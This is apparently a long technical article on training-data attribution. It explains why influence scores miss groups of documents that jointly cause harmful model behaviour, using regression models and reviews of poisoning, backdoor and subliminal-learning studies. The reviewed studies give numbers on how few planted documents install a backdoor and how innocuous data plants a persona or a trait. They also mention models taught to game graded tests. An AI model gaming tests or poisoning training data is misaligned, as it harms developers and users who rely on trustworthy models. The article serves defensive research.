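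More accurate derivatives don't help with this. If we fitted the earlier regression with ten culprits by gradient descent until it converged, and then applied MAGIC, each culprit would score 0.008 and the ordinary point would score −0.021. Although the derivatives are exact, the ordinary point has the largest score in absolute value, and the culprits' scores add up to 0.083 when their true joint effect is 0.909.

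In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such scores as more documents teach the same thing. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 50 invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the $N$ highest-scoring documents for a question about the fact. Random guessing would find 2% of them, whatever $N$ is.

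| Method | Share found with 1 document per fact | Share found with 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 90% | below 10% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 45% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution. Only a few words in each document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document weakens their effect. They also found that the usual training loss suppresses those same words, because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$, which is close to zero for any word the model already predicts with confidence. This is the same residual as in TRAK, so masking may explain part of the decline. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a dataset with 50 documents per fact is also 50 times as large.

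Removing the factor $1-p$ and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The change also helped on a different dataset of facts, where removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on the facts by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new ones.

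Without the residual, though, the score no longer estimates the effect of removing one document. It measures how strongly the document bears on the answer, whether or not the model has already learned that answer from other documents. In the ten-culprit regression, a score without the residual would rank points by position alone. It would find the culprits but, like leverage, could not distinguish them from harmless points equally far out.

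### Where the comparison with regression holds

Least squares has a single best fit, so removing a point has one definite effect. A neural network can reach many different sets of parameters with a similar loss, and training often stops before it reaches a minimum. The exact deletion identity therefore doesn't apply, and an analyst can't calculate a group's effect from its residuals and leverages. The basic mechanism is still the same as in least squares, because the model still learns from the remaining copies of a document what it would have learned from the missing one.

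Random seeds make the influence of one document harder to estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of an attribution score into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many training runs, which a better method could close. The other is the variation between runs on identical data, which no method can attribute to a document. A regression has no such variation, so even a change of 0.009 in the slope is exact and repeatable. In a language model, a masked document's effect can be too small to distinguish from this variation.

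Two identical documents can differ in influence if the model sees them at different times, unlike identical points in a regression, which always have the same influence. This creates another way for masking to occur. In the unrolling formula, each later update on a copy can shrink the effect of an earlier update on the model. If each update shrinks it by 10%, only about 0.5% of the original effect remains after 50 updates. Removing the early document then changes almost nothing, because the later copies would have moved the model to the same place anyway.

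Influence is even harder to estimate when a model is trained in stages. Bae and colleagues note that a standard influence function cannot separate one stage from another, and that a model may partly forget what it learned in the first. This is one reason Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models. They caution that their scores relate to how a response became available to the model before fine-tuning, and do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

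Language models usually have more parameters than training documents, which strengthens the comparison for near-copies. In a regression with few predictors, ordinary points constrain the same coefficients as the outliers and limit how far the outliers can move them. In a very large model, a group of similar documents may push the parameters in a direction that no other document constrains. Ridge regression shows how much this can matter. Suppose $k$ identical examples, each with curvature $c$, are alone in their direction, and only the ridge penalty $\lambda$ holds the parameters back. The set-deletion identity then gives

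$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } k}{\text{effect of removing one}} = k\left(1+(k-1)\frac{c}{\lambda}\right).$$

With ten copies and $c=\lambda$, the ratio is 100, as in the ten-culprit example. With $c=10\lambda$, it is 910. The large number of parameters has the opposite effect for unrelated documents, because their gradients can be almost perpendicular, so their effects come closer to adding up. Existing theory doesn't settle how strong either tendency is in practice. The main theorems of Tong and colleagues, for instance, require fewer parameters than examples.

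Finally, a regression outlier departs from a pattern that most of the data follow, but harmful documents may be common, or even make up the whole dataset, as with the career advice. The model may also predict them well. This weakens the part of the comparison that concerns outliers. It also makes swamping harder to define, because swamping presupposes that some examples are deviant, whereas masking of influence requires only a chosen behaviour and several documents that push it the same way.

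### Three reasons for a score near zero

A document can score near zero because it has nothing to do with the behaviour, because its effect is real but too small to stand out from the variation between training runs, or because similar documents are masking its effect. The score alone is not enough to tell which reason applies. For example, a soup recipe and one of a thousand near-identical pieces of bad advice can both score 0.0001.

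Retraining without the document could in principle distinguish a very small effect from none, but this would be impractical in the career-advice experiment, where the average effect was 0.004 points per document. Because of sampling noise alone, detecting a difference that small with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 5.7 million fine-tuning runs with the document and as many without it. Collecting more answers from each model would reduce the sampling noise, but not the differences between runs.

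Fixing the random seed and measuring a log-probability instead of a rate removes the noise, so even a tiny effect can be measured. However, the result applies only to that seed, and the effect could have the opposite sign under another. These steps don't reveal masking either, because a masked document's leave-one-out effect is close to zero even when measured exactly. To find out whether other documents are masking it, an experimenter has to remove some of them too, or train on a dataset without them.

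### How well the scores predict retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. The tester retrains the model many times, each time without a different random subset of the training data. The score is the rank correlation between the results and the predictions made by summing the documents' influence scores, so 1 means that the method puts all the subsets in the right order.

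MAGIC does very well on this test when the randomness is fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and removed a random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test on two smaller models:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |
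| Image classifier with 10 million parameters | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Ilyas and Engstrom also found that the estimates become less accurate as a larger share of the training documents is removed, because the model's response to changes in the documents' weights departs further from the derivative's linear approximation.

Even a near-perfect result is weak evidence that a method can handle masking, because the subsets are random. The children's story dataset has 2,048 training examples. If ten of them were jointly responsible for some output, a random 5% would include all ten less than once in ten trillion draws. Typically it would include one or none, and the others would mask any effect of the removal. Removing a random half, as Park and colleagues did, would remove all ten about once in a thousand draws. A method could therefore miss the group completely and still score close to 1.

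Jiao and colleagues argue that retraining tests are too expensive for large models, since even this one takes hundreds of runs. DATE-LM mostly measures how useful the scores are for practical tasks. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe replies to unsafe requests. The table shows how well the methods ranked the unsafe examples, where 1 is perfect. The attribution scores come from a model with a billion parameters. LESS is a form of gradient similarity adjusted for the training algorithm.

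| Method | Standard version | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard (text classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often ranked the safe replies as unsafe because the two kinds of text look alike. This resembles swamping, but it is swamping only if the safe replies lose their high scores when the unsafe examples are removed, which the benchmark doesn't test.

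No method was best on every task. For tracing facts to their sources, LESS was the best method for one small model, and cosine similarity between gradients was the best for another. With the 8-billion-parameter model, cosine similarity found 63% of the relevant documents within the top 50, the same as a simple comparison of the model's internal representations. The dot product of the gradients, which differs from cosine similarity only because it doesn't adjust for their length, found 23%.

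Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested how closely 12 attribution methods agree. They used seven models, each fine-tuned for five tasks, and scored 1,000 random training documents in each case. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Agreement between these families was low. Within the gradient family, the rankings from gradient similarity were almost uncorrelated with those from an influence function that includes the Hessian.

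Yet the scores from one of these gradient methods could often predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on individual comparisons while disagreeing on the whole ranking. However, they fitted a separate predictor for each query, and each predictor could reverse the order. Two methods could therefore do well on this test while disagreeing about whether a document raised or lowered an output. The study measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which method is right.

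## How documents can be jointly responsible for a harmful behaviour

The ten bad points in the regression example masked one another because deleting one left nine copies in place. Repeated training documents can mask one another in the same way, but documents can also be jointly responsible for a behaviour without being similar. The behaviour may appear only when enough documents support it, or each document may contribute so little that only a large collection has a visible effect. These cases differ in how many documents an engineer has to remove before the behaviour changes.

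### Repeated documents

The earlier ridge regression example gave the ratio between the joint and single effects of identical documents whose gradient direction no other documents share. The effects themselves show how quickly a document's leave-one-out effect shrinks as copies are added. Suppose $m$ such documents teach a model, again treated as linear in its parameters, to output 1 where it previously output 0. The kernel value $k$ is the squared length of their shared gradient, and it measures how strongly learning from one copy changes the prediction for another. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

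Moving the prediction from 0 to $p$ then requires moving the parameters by a distance of $p/\sqrt{k}$. Training balances the remaining error on the $m$ copies against the penalty for this movement, so it minimises

$$m(1-p)^2+\lambda\,\frac{p^2}{k}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_m=\frac{mk}{mk+\lambda}.$$

Removing one copy changes the prediction by

$$p_m-p_{m-1}=\frac{k\lambda}{(mk+\lambda)\bigl((m-1)k+\lambda\bigr)}.$$

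With $k=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the effects are:

| Copies | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.024 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Adding a second copy reduces the single-deletion effect by 95%. Even deleting nine of the ten copies lowers the prediction only from 0.990 to 0.909, so a filter that catches 90% of the copies achieves about 8% of the possible reduction.

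Real documents are more often paraphrases than exact copies. We can model paraphrases by splitting each document's gradient into a part that all $m$ documents share, with squared length $s$, and a part of its own, with squared length $u$. For a question that depends only on the shared part, the prediction becomes $ms/(ms+u+\lambda)$. With $s=u=0.5$ and $\lambda$ still 0.1, removing one of ten paraphrases changes the prediction by 0.0105, and removing all ten changes it by 0.893. The joint effect is 85 times the single one, compared with 910 times for exact copies. *Integrated Influence* (2025) similarly notes that leaving out one example suppresses the information unique to it, but not the information it shares with others.

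Experiments on memorised text show how hard it can be to remove every document that teaches a model the same thing. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected passages that the models could complete word for word. The researchers then deleted every training sequence that shared a run of words of a chosen length with one of those passages, and trained again. The new models could still complete some of the passages. This could be because the matching rule missed close variants, or because the models worked out the text from general patterns. In either case, more documents supported the completion than contained it.

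Large image datasets can contain even more overlap. *When AI art has no author*, a 2026 WebWire press release on MIT research, reports that pictures from models trained on large datasets often cannot be traced to any single training image, or even to all the images by one artist.

Repetition also affects the scores used to estimate the effect of removing documents. In the experiment on invented facts described earlier, TRAK and EK-FAC found a smaller share of the relevant documents when more documents taught each fact. Yu and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding facts while keeping the number of documents per fact fixed. This hurt attribution less, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the decline. Their test measured whether the methods ranked the relevant documents highly, not what happened when those documents were removed.

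### A behaviour that needs a minimum number of documents

In the repetition model, a single document is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but other behaviours may need many documents. A simplified model of such behaviours has $n$ interchangeable planted documents, and the behaviour appears in full if at least $t$ of them are present and not at all otherwise.

Suppose there are 250 planted documents and the behaviour needs at least 200 of them. Every leave-one-out effect is zero, because the remaining 249 documents are still enough. Removing 50 documents also changes nothing, but removing 51 ends the behaviour. If the behaviour instead needs all 250, removing any one of them ends it, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. These effects add up to 250, but removing all the documents together has an effect of just 1. The sum of leave-one-out effects can therefore miss a group's effect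 entirely or overstate it 250-fold.

A real threshold would probably vary between training runs, with the random seed and the order of the data. If it averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and follows a normal distribution, the average effects are no longer exactly zero or one:

| Removed from 250 | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 1 document | 0.0009 |
| 51 documents | 0.51 |
| 100 documents | 0.99 |

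Fifty-one single effects would add up to only 0.05, a tenth of the true effect of removing 51 documents.

The career-advice experiment on emergent misalignment suggests a threshold of this kind. A random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 documents, produced the full misalignment rate, but Paulo and colleagues found that 1%, or 59 documents, did not. If the threshold lies between those numbers, an engineer removing documents at random from the full 5,900 would have to delete more than 5,600 before the rate fell much.

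However, the threshold may partly reflect the amount of training. With 16 documents per update and one pass through the data, the model gets only about four updates from 59 documents, all during the ten-step learning-rate warmup. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the 1% of documents with the highest influence scores restored most of the misalignment, while the 1% with the lowest scores barely raised it. The number of documents needed therefore depends on which ones remain.

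### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

The Shapley value offers a way to divide a joint effect among documents so that the shares add up correctly. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation between players in a game. For training data, imagine adding the documents one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the average change when it joins, taken over all possible orders:

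$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ documents, and $v(S)$ is the strength of the behaviour after training on only the documents in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the documents in $S$ come before document $i$ in a random order. In any one order, the changes from adding each document sum to the total effect, so their averages do too.

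In the threshold model, a document changes the outcome only if it brings the total to $t$. Each of the 250 documents is equally likely to do this, so each one's share is $1/250=0.004$, whatever the threshold is.

| Documents needed, out of 250 | Leave-one-out effect of each | Sum of these effects | Shapley value of each | Fewest removals that end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 250 |
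| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 51 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.004 | 1 |

The Shapley value therefore avoids masking. In the repetition example, it gives each of the ten copies 0.099, ninety times its leave-one-out effect. But an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know how many documents to remove, which is in the last column of the table. The Shapley values divide responsibility among the documents but don't show this number, since they are identical in all three rows.

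Exact calculation is also infeasible for a language model, since even 250 documents have about $1.8\times10^{75}$ subsets. And much of the average comes from training sets far smaller than the real one, where a document may have an effect it never has in practice.

### How many planted documents a backdoor needs

Poisoning experiments come closest to the threshold model, because the experimenters plant the documents themselves and can vary their number. These experiments usually study backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

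In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and trained each configuration with three random seeds. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

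Comparisons between these models give approximate leave-group-out effects. The backdoor still works when the planted group is cut from 500 documents to 250, but fails when it is cut to 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and treated an increase of 50 as the threshold for a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200. Removing 150 of those documents therefore lowered the increase by at least 150, an average of at least one unit per document.

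That average is a poor guide to the effect of the first removal. Removing one of 250 documents does almost nothing if the threshold is around 150, but could have a large effect if the threshold is close to 250. Souly and colleagues did not report removing documents one at a time, and with three runs per setting they could not have detected a change of one unit in 200 unless the runs were extremely consistent.

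Other behaviours seem to need more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that carry out tasks by running computer commands. The planted text made up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and all later training used clean data. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The success rate rose with model size:

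| Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

Models trained without the planted text never produced the command, so the whole effect belongs to the planted group.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of planted text, using a different trigger that worked less well. The largest model's success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. At the same number of documents per token, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents and 0.01% is about 50,000. Removing those 450,000 documents therefore lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points, an average of about 0.00004 points per document. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, since they trained only one model for each setting.

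Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed produced a much weaker effect. The behaviours, the later training and the measures of success all differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. It does show that 250 documents is not a general minimum for poisoning, and an engineer can't assume that the group size for one behaviour applies to another.

### Facts that are harmless one at a time

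Planted documents need not look harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact, such as a liking for Wagner's music, is innocuous and fits many other people. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

We can treat training as inference about who would give these answers. Suppose the odds that the speaker is Hitler start at one to a million, and each fact multiplies them by 1.5. If the facts count as independent evidence, the odds after $n$ facts are $10^{-6}\times1.5^n$.

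| Facts in the training data | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000015 |
| 20 | 0.003 |
| 34 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.998 |
| 90 | almost 1 |

One fact alone has almost no effect. Once all 90 are present, removing one changes the probability by less than one in ten billion. An engineer would have to remove 56 of them to bring the probability below one half. The multiplication produces a threshold even though no fact is a copy of another.

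The numbers are illustrative, and fine-tuning does not literally update odds this way. The 90 facts together produce the persona, but a few distinctive facts may account for most of the effect. If they do, the effective group would be much smaller than 90, and some leave-one-out effects could be large.

Another experiment used advice that is appropriate where it appears but not elsewhere. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 examples from settings where selecting by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. A similar dataset on sharing research data and open-source code raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about users'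 privacy from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

Bakman and colleagues had already removed any training example that a language model judged misaligned, so a filter that reads documents one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The harm came when the trained model applied the examples' lesson to a different subject. The examples all teach roughly the same lesson, so they may mask one another as paraphrases do, but the researchers measured the effect of whole datasets, not single examples.

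### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that another copy of the same model generated, although the data never mentions the trait. Even taken together, the documents have no visible connection with the behaviour.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used the standard design:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal.
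2. Have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that refers to the animal.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. Ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

For many animals, the student acquired the teacher's preference. Blank and colleagues traced this mainly to one direction in the model's internal activations. The teacher's instruction shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and training shifts the student's the same way. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. The training gradients had a small but consistent component along the direction, so each sequence carries only a little of the signal.

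Blank and colleagues found the effect only when they trained small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA, and not when they updated all the model's parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the same limitation, though it also notes earlier demonstrations through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training on the same number sequences. A student that learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token recovered the direction of the trait almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences, but one that learned only from the tokens the teacher happened to produce fell well short even with tens of thousands. So a few hundred sequences are enough to identify the trait, and the rest are needed mainly to average out the randomness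 in the teacher's choice of tokens.

Suppose each sequence pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected total push grows in proportion to their number, but the random variation in that total grows only with the square root of the number of sequences.

| Sequences | Expected total push | Standard deviation of the total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
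| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 200 | 4 |

A single sequence has only a 50.8% chance of pushing the model towards the trait, but ten thousand together will almost certainly do so.

This differs from masking, because the pushes add up exactly in this model and a sum of accurate scores would give the right total. The individual scores are hard to interpret, however, because they are nearly all noise. Removing the 100 top-scoring sequences of the 10,000 would lower the total push by about 268, which is more than the expected total of 200. Removing a random 100 would lower the expected total by only 2. Yet the teacher produced the top 100 in the same way as all the others, and chance would again determine which sequences scored highest in a new batch from the same teacher. If the trait also appears only above a certain total push, the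 sequences' effects on behaviour would not add up, even though their pushes do.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, likewise consider attribution much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

Removing documents may also have less effect than replacing them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that models pick up from a teacher's answers during fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, these traits remained when the prompts and answers were both removed, but disappeared when the prompts were kept and another model's answers were used. Possibly the teacher's remaining answers are enough to transmit the trait, while the new answers train the model against it. The set would then have a leave-group-out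 effect near zero, even though replacing its answers would change the behaviour.

### When clean documents are part of the cause

The groups described so far contain only documents that push the model towards the behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that ordinary documents can also be a necessary part of the group. They instructed a teacher to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 number sequences for prompts that contained the name Michael. A student trained on these sequences alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for prompts with another name or no name, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

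Extra training doesn't explain this, since the same number of updates on the 5,000 sequences alone still had no effect. More of the teacher's sequences did not replace the clean ones either, as twenty times as many produced at most 4.0% German answers.

Replacing some bad examples with clean ones can make a model more misaligned. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 970 examples, some or all of which showed an assistant gaming the test it was being graded on, under an instruction that asked for this. When all 970 did, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 (20%) did, and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%. Using mathematics problems as the clean examples gave 6.0% instead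 of 15.7%, which suggests that the clean examples have to resemble the bad ones to have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned examples, the two always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either. It attributes the trait to the task, because that takes a smaller change in the parameters. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student shows this fraction of the trait when it sees the trigger:

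$$R=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly the penalty resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $q$ measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones. The researchers chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, $q=1$, and the 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples of the German experiment, the formula gives the following removal effects:

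| Removed | Fraction of the trait that remains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.760 | |
| One clean example | 0.760 | 0.00000009 |
| One poisoned example | 0.760 | 0.00003 |
| All clean examples | 0.032 | 0.729 |
| All poisoned examples | 0 | 0.760 |

Within each group, the examples mask one another, so leave-one-out understates their effects. It overstates the effects of the two groups, as it does for individual documents when a behaviour needs all 250 planted documents. Removing either group almost eliminates the trait, so the two group effects add up to nearly twice the total. In the German experiment itself, each group has an effect of 72 points, and the Shapley value would give each 36, which would assign half the responsibility to documents with nothing wrong with them.

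The regression doesn't fully account for the results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can never transmit much of the trait, but one of the two models tested learned to answer in German from 50,000 of them. Clean data also can't make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean sequences, the other model still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait.

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, which may seem to conflict with these results. But their fine-tuning datasets already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, because each poisoned example was matched by one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal.

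Training on a suspicious group alone therefore can't reliably show that the group is harmless, because it may need other documents to have its effect. As a group, the clean examples also fit the definition of swamping, because they are ordinary documents whose removal would reduce the German answers by 72 points, but only while the poisoned documents are present. An engineer who deleted the clean examples would stop the behaviour but leave all 5,000 poisoned sequences in the dataset, and the next batch of similar clean data could bring the behaviour back.

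## Estimating the effect of groups of documents in neural networks

An engineer who suspects a group of documents can estimate its effect without retraining the model by adding up the documents' influence scores. The sum leaves out interactions between documents, but it may still show which of several suspected groups has the largest effect.

### Adding up influence scores

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using five datasets that included hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. They built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They wanted to make the sums as inaccurate as possible, so most groups consisted of examples likely to act together, such as those with similar features, similar gradients or a strong influence on the same test example.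 They then retrained a logistic regression without each group in turn and compared the true effects with the sums.

The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually understated the effects, sometimes by a large factor. As in least squares, most of the error came from using the curvature of the full dataset. When Koh and colleagues instead used the curvature of the remaining examples, a method called a one-step Newton approximation, the predictions were close to the retrained results on most datasets. For $k$ identical examples, this correction multiplies the sum by $1/(1-kh)$, where $h$ corresponds to the leverage of one copy.

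This factor can be large for one group and close to 1 for another, so the ranking can be wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the sums had little correlation with the Newton estimates, or even had the opposite sign. They could not explain why the two agreed so much better on real datasets.

Summed influence scores that rank given groups well may also fail to find an unknown group. The eight points used earlier to show amplification form 28 pairs. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between summed influence scores and true effects is 0.985, as high as in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Yet the pair with the largest effect, the two points at $(3,4)$, ranks only sixth by summed score, and the top-ranked pair has less than half its effect. A rank correlation gives every group equal weight, so one bad mistake at the top barely lowers it. With 1,700 groups, a method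 could place the most influential group in the middle of the ranking, order all the others perfectly, and still have a rank correlation of 0.999.

### Adding an interaction term

Two papers improve on the sum by adding terms for pairs of documents. To see where these terms come from, write the estimated movement of the parameters after removing document $m$ as

$$d_m = \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m,\hat\theta), \qquad d_S=\sum_{m\in S}d_m.$$

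The additive score is then $A(S) = -\nabla f^\top d_S$. It makes two simplifications, using the curvature $H$ of the full dataset and treating the behaviour $f$ as a linear function of the parameters.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, address the curvature. Let $K_S=\frac1n\sum_{m\in S}\nabla^2_\theta\ell(z_m,\hat\theta)$ be the part of the curvature that disappears with the group. A Newton step with the remaining curvature $H-K_S$ moves the parameters by

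$$(H-K_S)^{-1}H\,d_S = d_S + H^{-1}K_S\,d_S + (H^{-1}K_S)^2d_S+\cdots$$

The additive score keeps only the first term. Basu and colleagues keep the second too, which is a sum over pairs of documents. Pairs matter because removing document $i$ leaves the parameters less constrained, so removing document $j$ moves them further. They also rescale both terms to keep the total weight of the data constant, which makes little difference for small groups.

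For a line through the origin, $H^{-1}K_S$ is the group's total leverage $h_S$, and the series adds up to the exact factor $1/(1-h_S)$. The second-order estimate multiplies the additive one by only $1+h_S$, so it is at most twice as large. For the ten culprits in the earlier regression, it raises the estimate from 0.083 to 0.158, but the true effect is 0.909. Reaching 90% of the true effect would take 25 terms.

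Basu and colleagues tested their second-order estimate on logistic regression, with groups of up to 60% of the data. When they removed half of a set of handwritten digits, the second-order estimate's correlation with retraining was more than 55% higher than the first-order estimate's. For groups of examples from the same class, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size. But on a small neural network, neither estimate correlated significantly with the true effects. They also searched for the most influential group using the second-order estimate, but judged the groups they found by that same estimate rather than by retraining.

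Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the additive estimate of the parameter movement and instead allow for curvature in the behaviour. If $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, then expanding $f$ to second order gives

$$\Delta(S)\approx A(S)-\frac12\,d_S^\top H_f\,d_S = A(S)-\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}d_i^\top H_f\,d_j.$$

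The interaction between two different documents is therefore $-d_i^\top H_f d_j$. When $f$ is the log-probability of a harmful answer, $f$ usually falls more and more steeply as the parameters move away from those that favour the answer. Two documents that move the parameters in a similar direction then have a positive interaction, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

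Heo and colleagues compared this estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Each group consisted of one random example and the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own, usually 400 examples in total. Summed influence scores had a rank correlation near zero with the retraining results in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67, while Basu and colleagues' term gave unstable results.

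They also used the interaction term to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they used a greedy procedure to select 5% of about 270,000 examples, then fine-tuned the model on the selection. The table shows average test scores.

| Selection method | All seven tasks | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| With the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |
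| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Text similarity (NV-Embed) | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| Similarity of internal states (RDS+) | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| Summed influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |

Summed influence did worse than random selection because the top-scoring examples were too similar. The interaction term penalises examples that resemble those already chosen. This helps when building a training set, but an engineer looking for the cause of a behaviour needs to find the similar documents too. Neither experiment tested whether the term can find an unknown group whose removal would change the model.

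It may well miss a heavily masked one. As with TRAK's scores, every $d_m$ is close to zero if the model already predicts the answer almost perfectly, and the product of two of them is even smaller. The term is exactly zero when $f$ is linear in the parameters. The slope in the ten-culprit example is linear in this sense, so Heo and colleagues' estimate for the culprits would remain at 0.083.

### Regression on random subsets

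Datamodels avoid gradients altogether. An experimenter chooses a share $\alpha$ of the documents to keep, draws many random subsets of that size, trains a model on each and measures the behaviour. A linear regression then predicts the behaviour from the documents present in the subset $R$:

$$\hat f(R) = b+\sum_{m\in R}w_m.$$

The prediction is additive, but the weights come from models trained without many of the other documents. If each subset includes each document independently with probability $\alpha$, and the experimenter trains enough models, $w_m$ is the average effect of adding document $m$ to a random fraction $\alpha$ of the rest. Some of those subsets will contain few documents like $m$, which weakens the masking.

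Whether this reveals a group depends heavily on $\alpha$. Take the earlier threshold model, with 250 planted documents of which at least 200 must be present for the behaviour to appear:

| Share of the data kept | Planted documents kept, on average | Models that show the behaviour | Weight of each planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | about 1 in $10^{22}$ | almost 0 |
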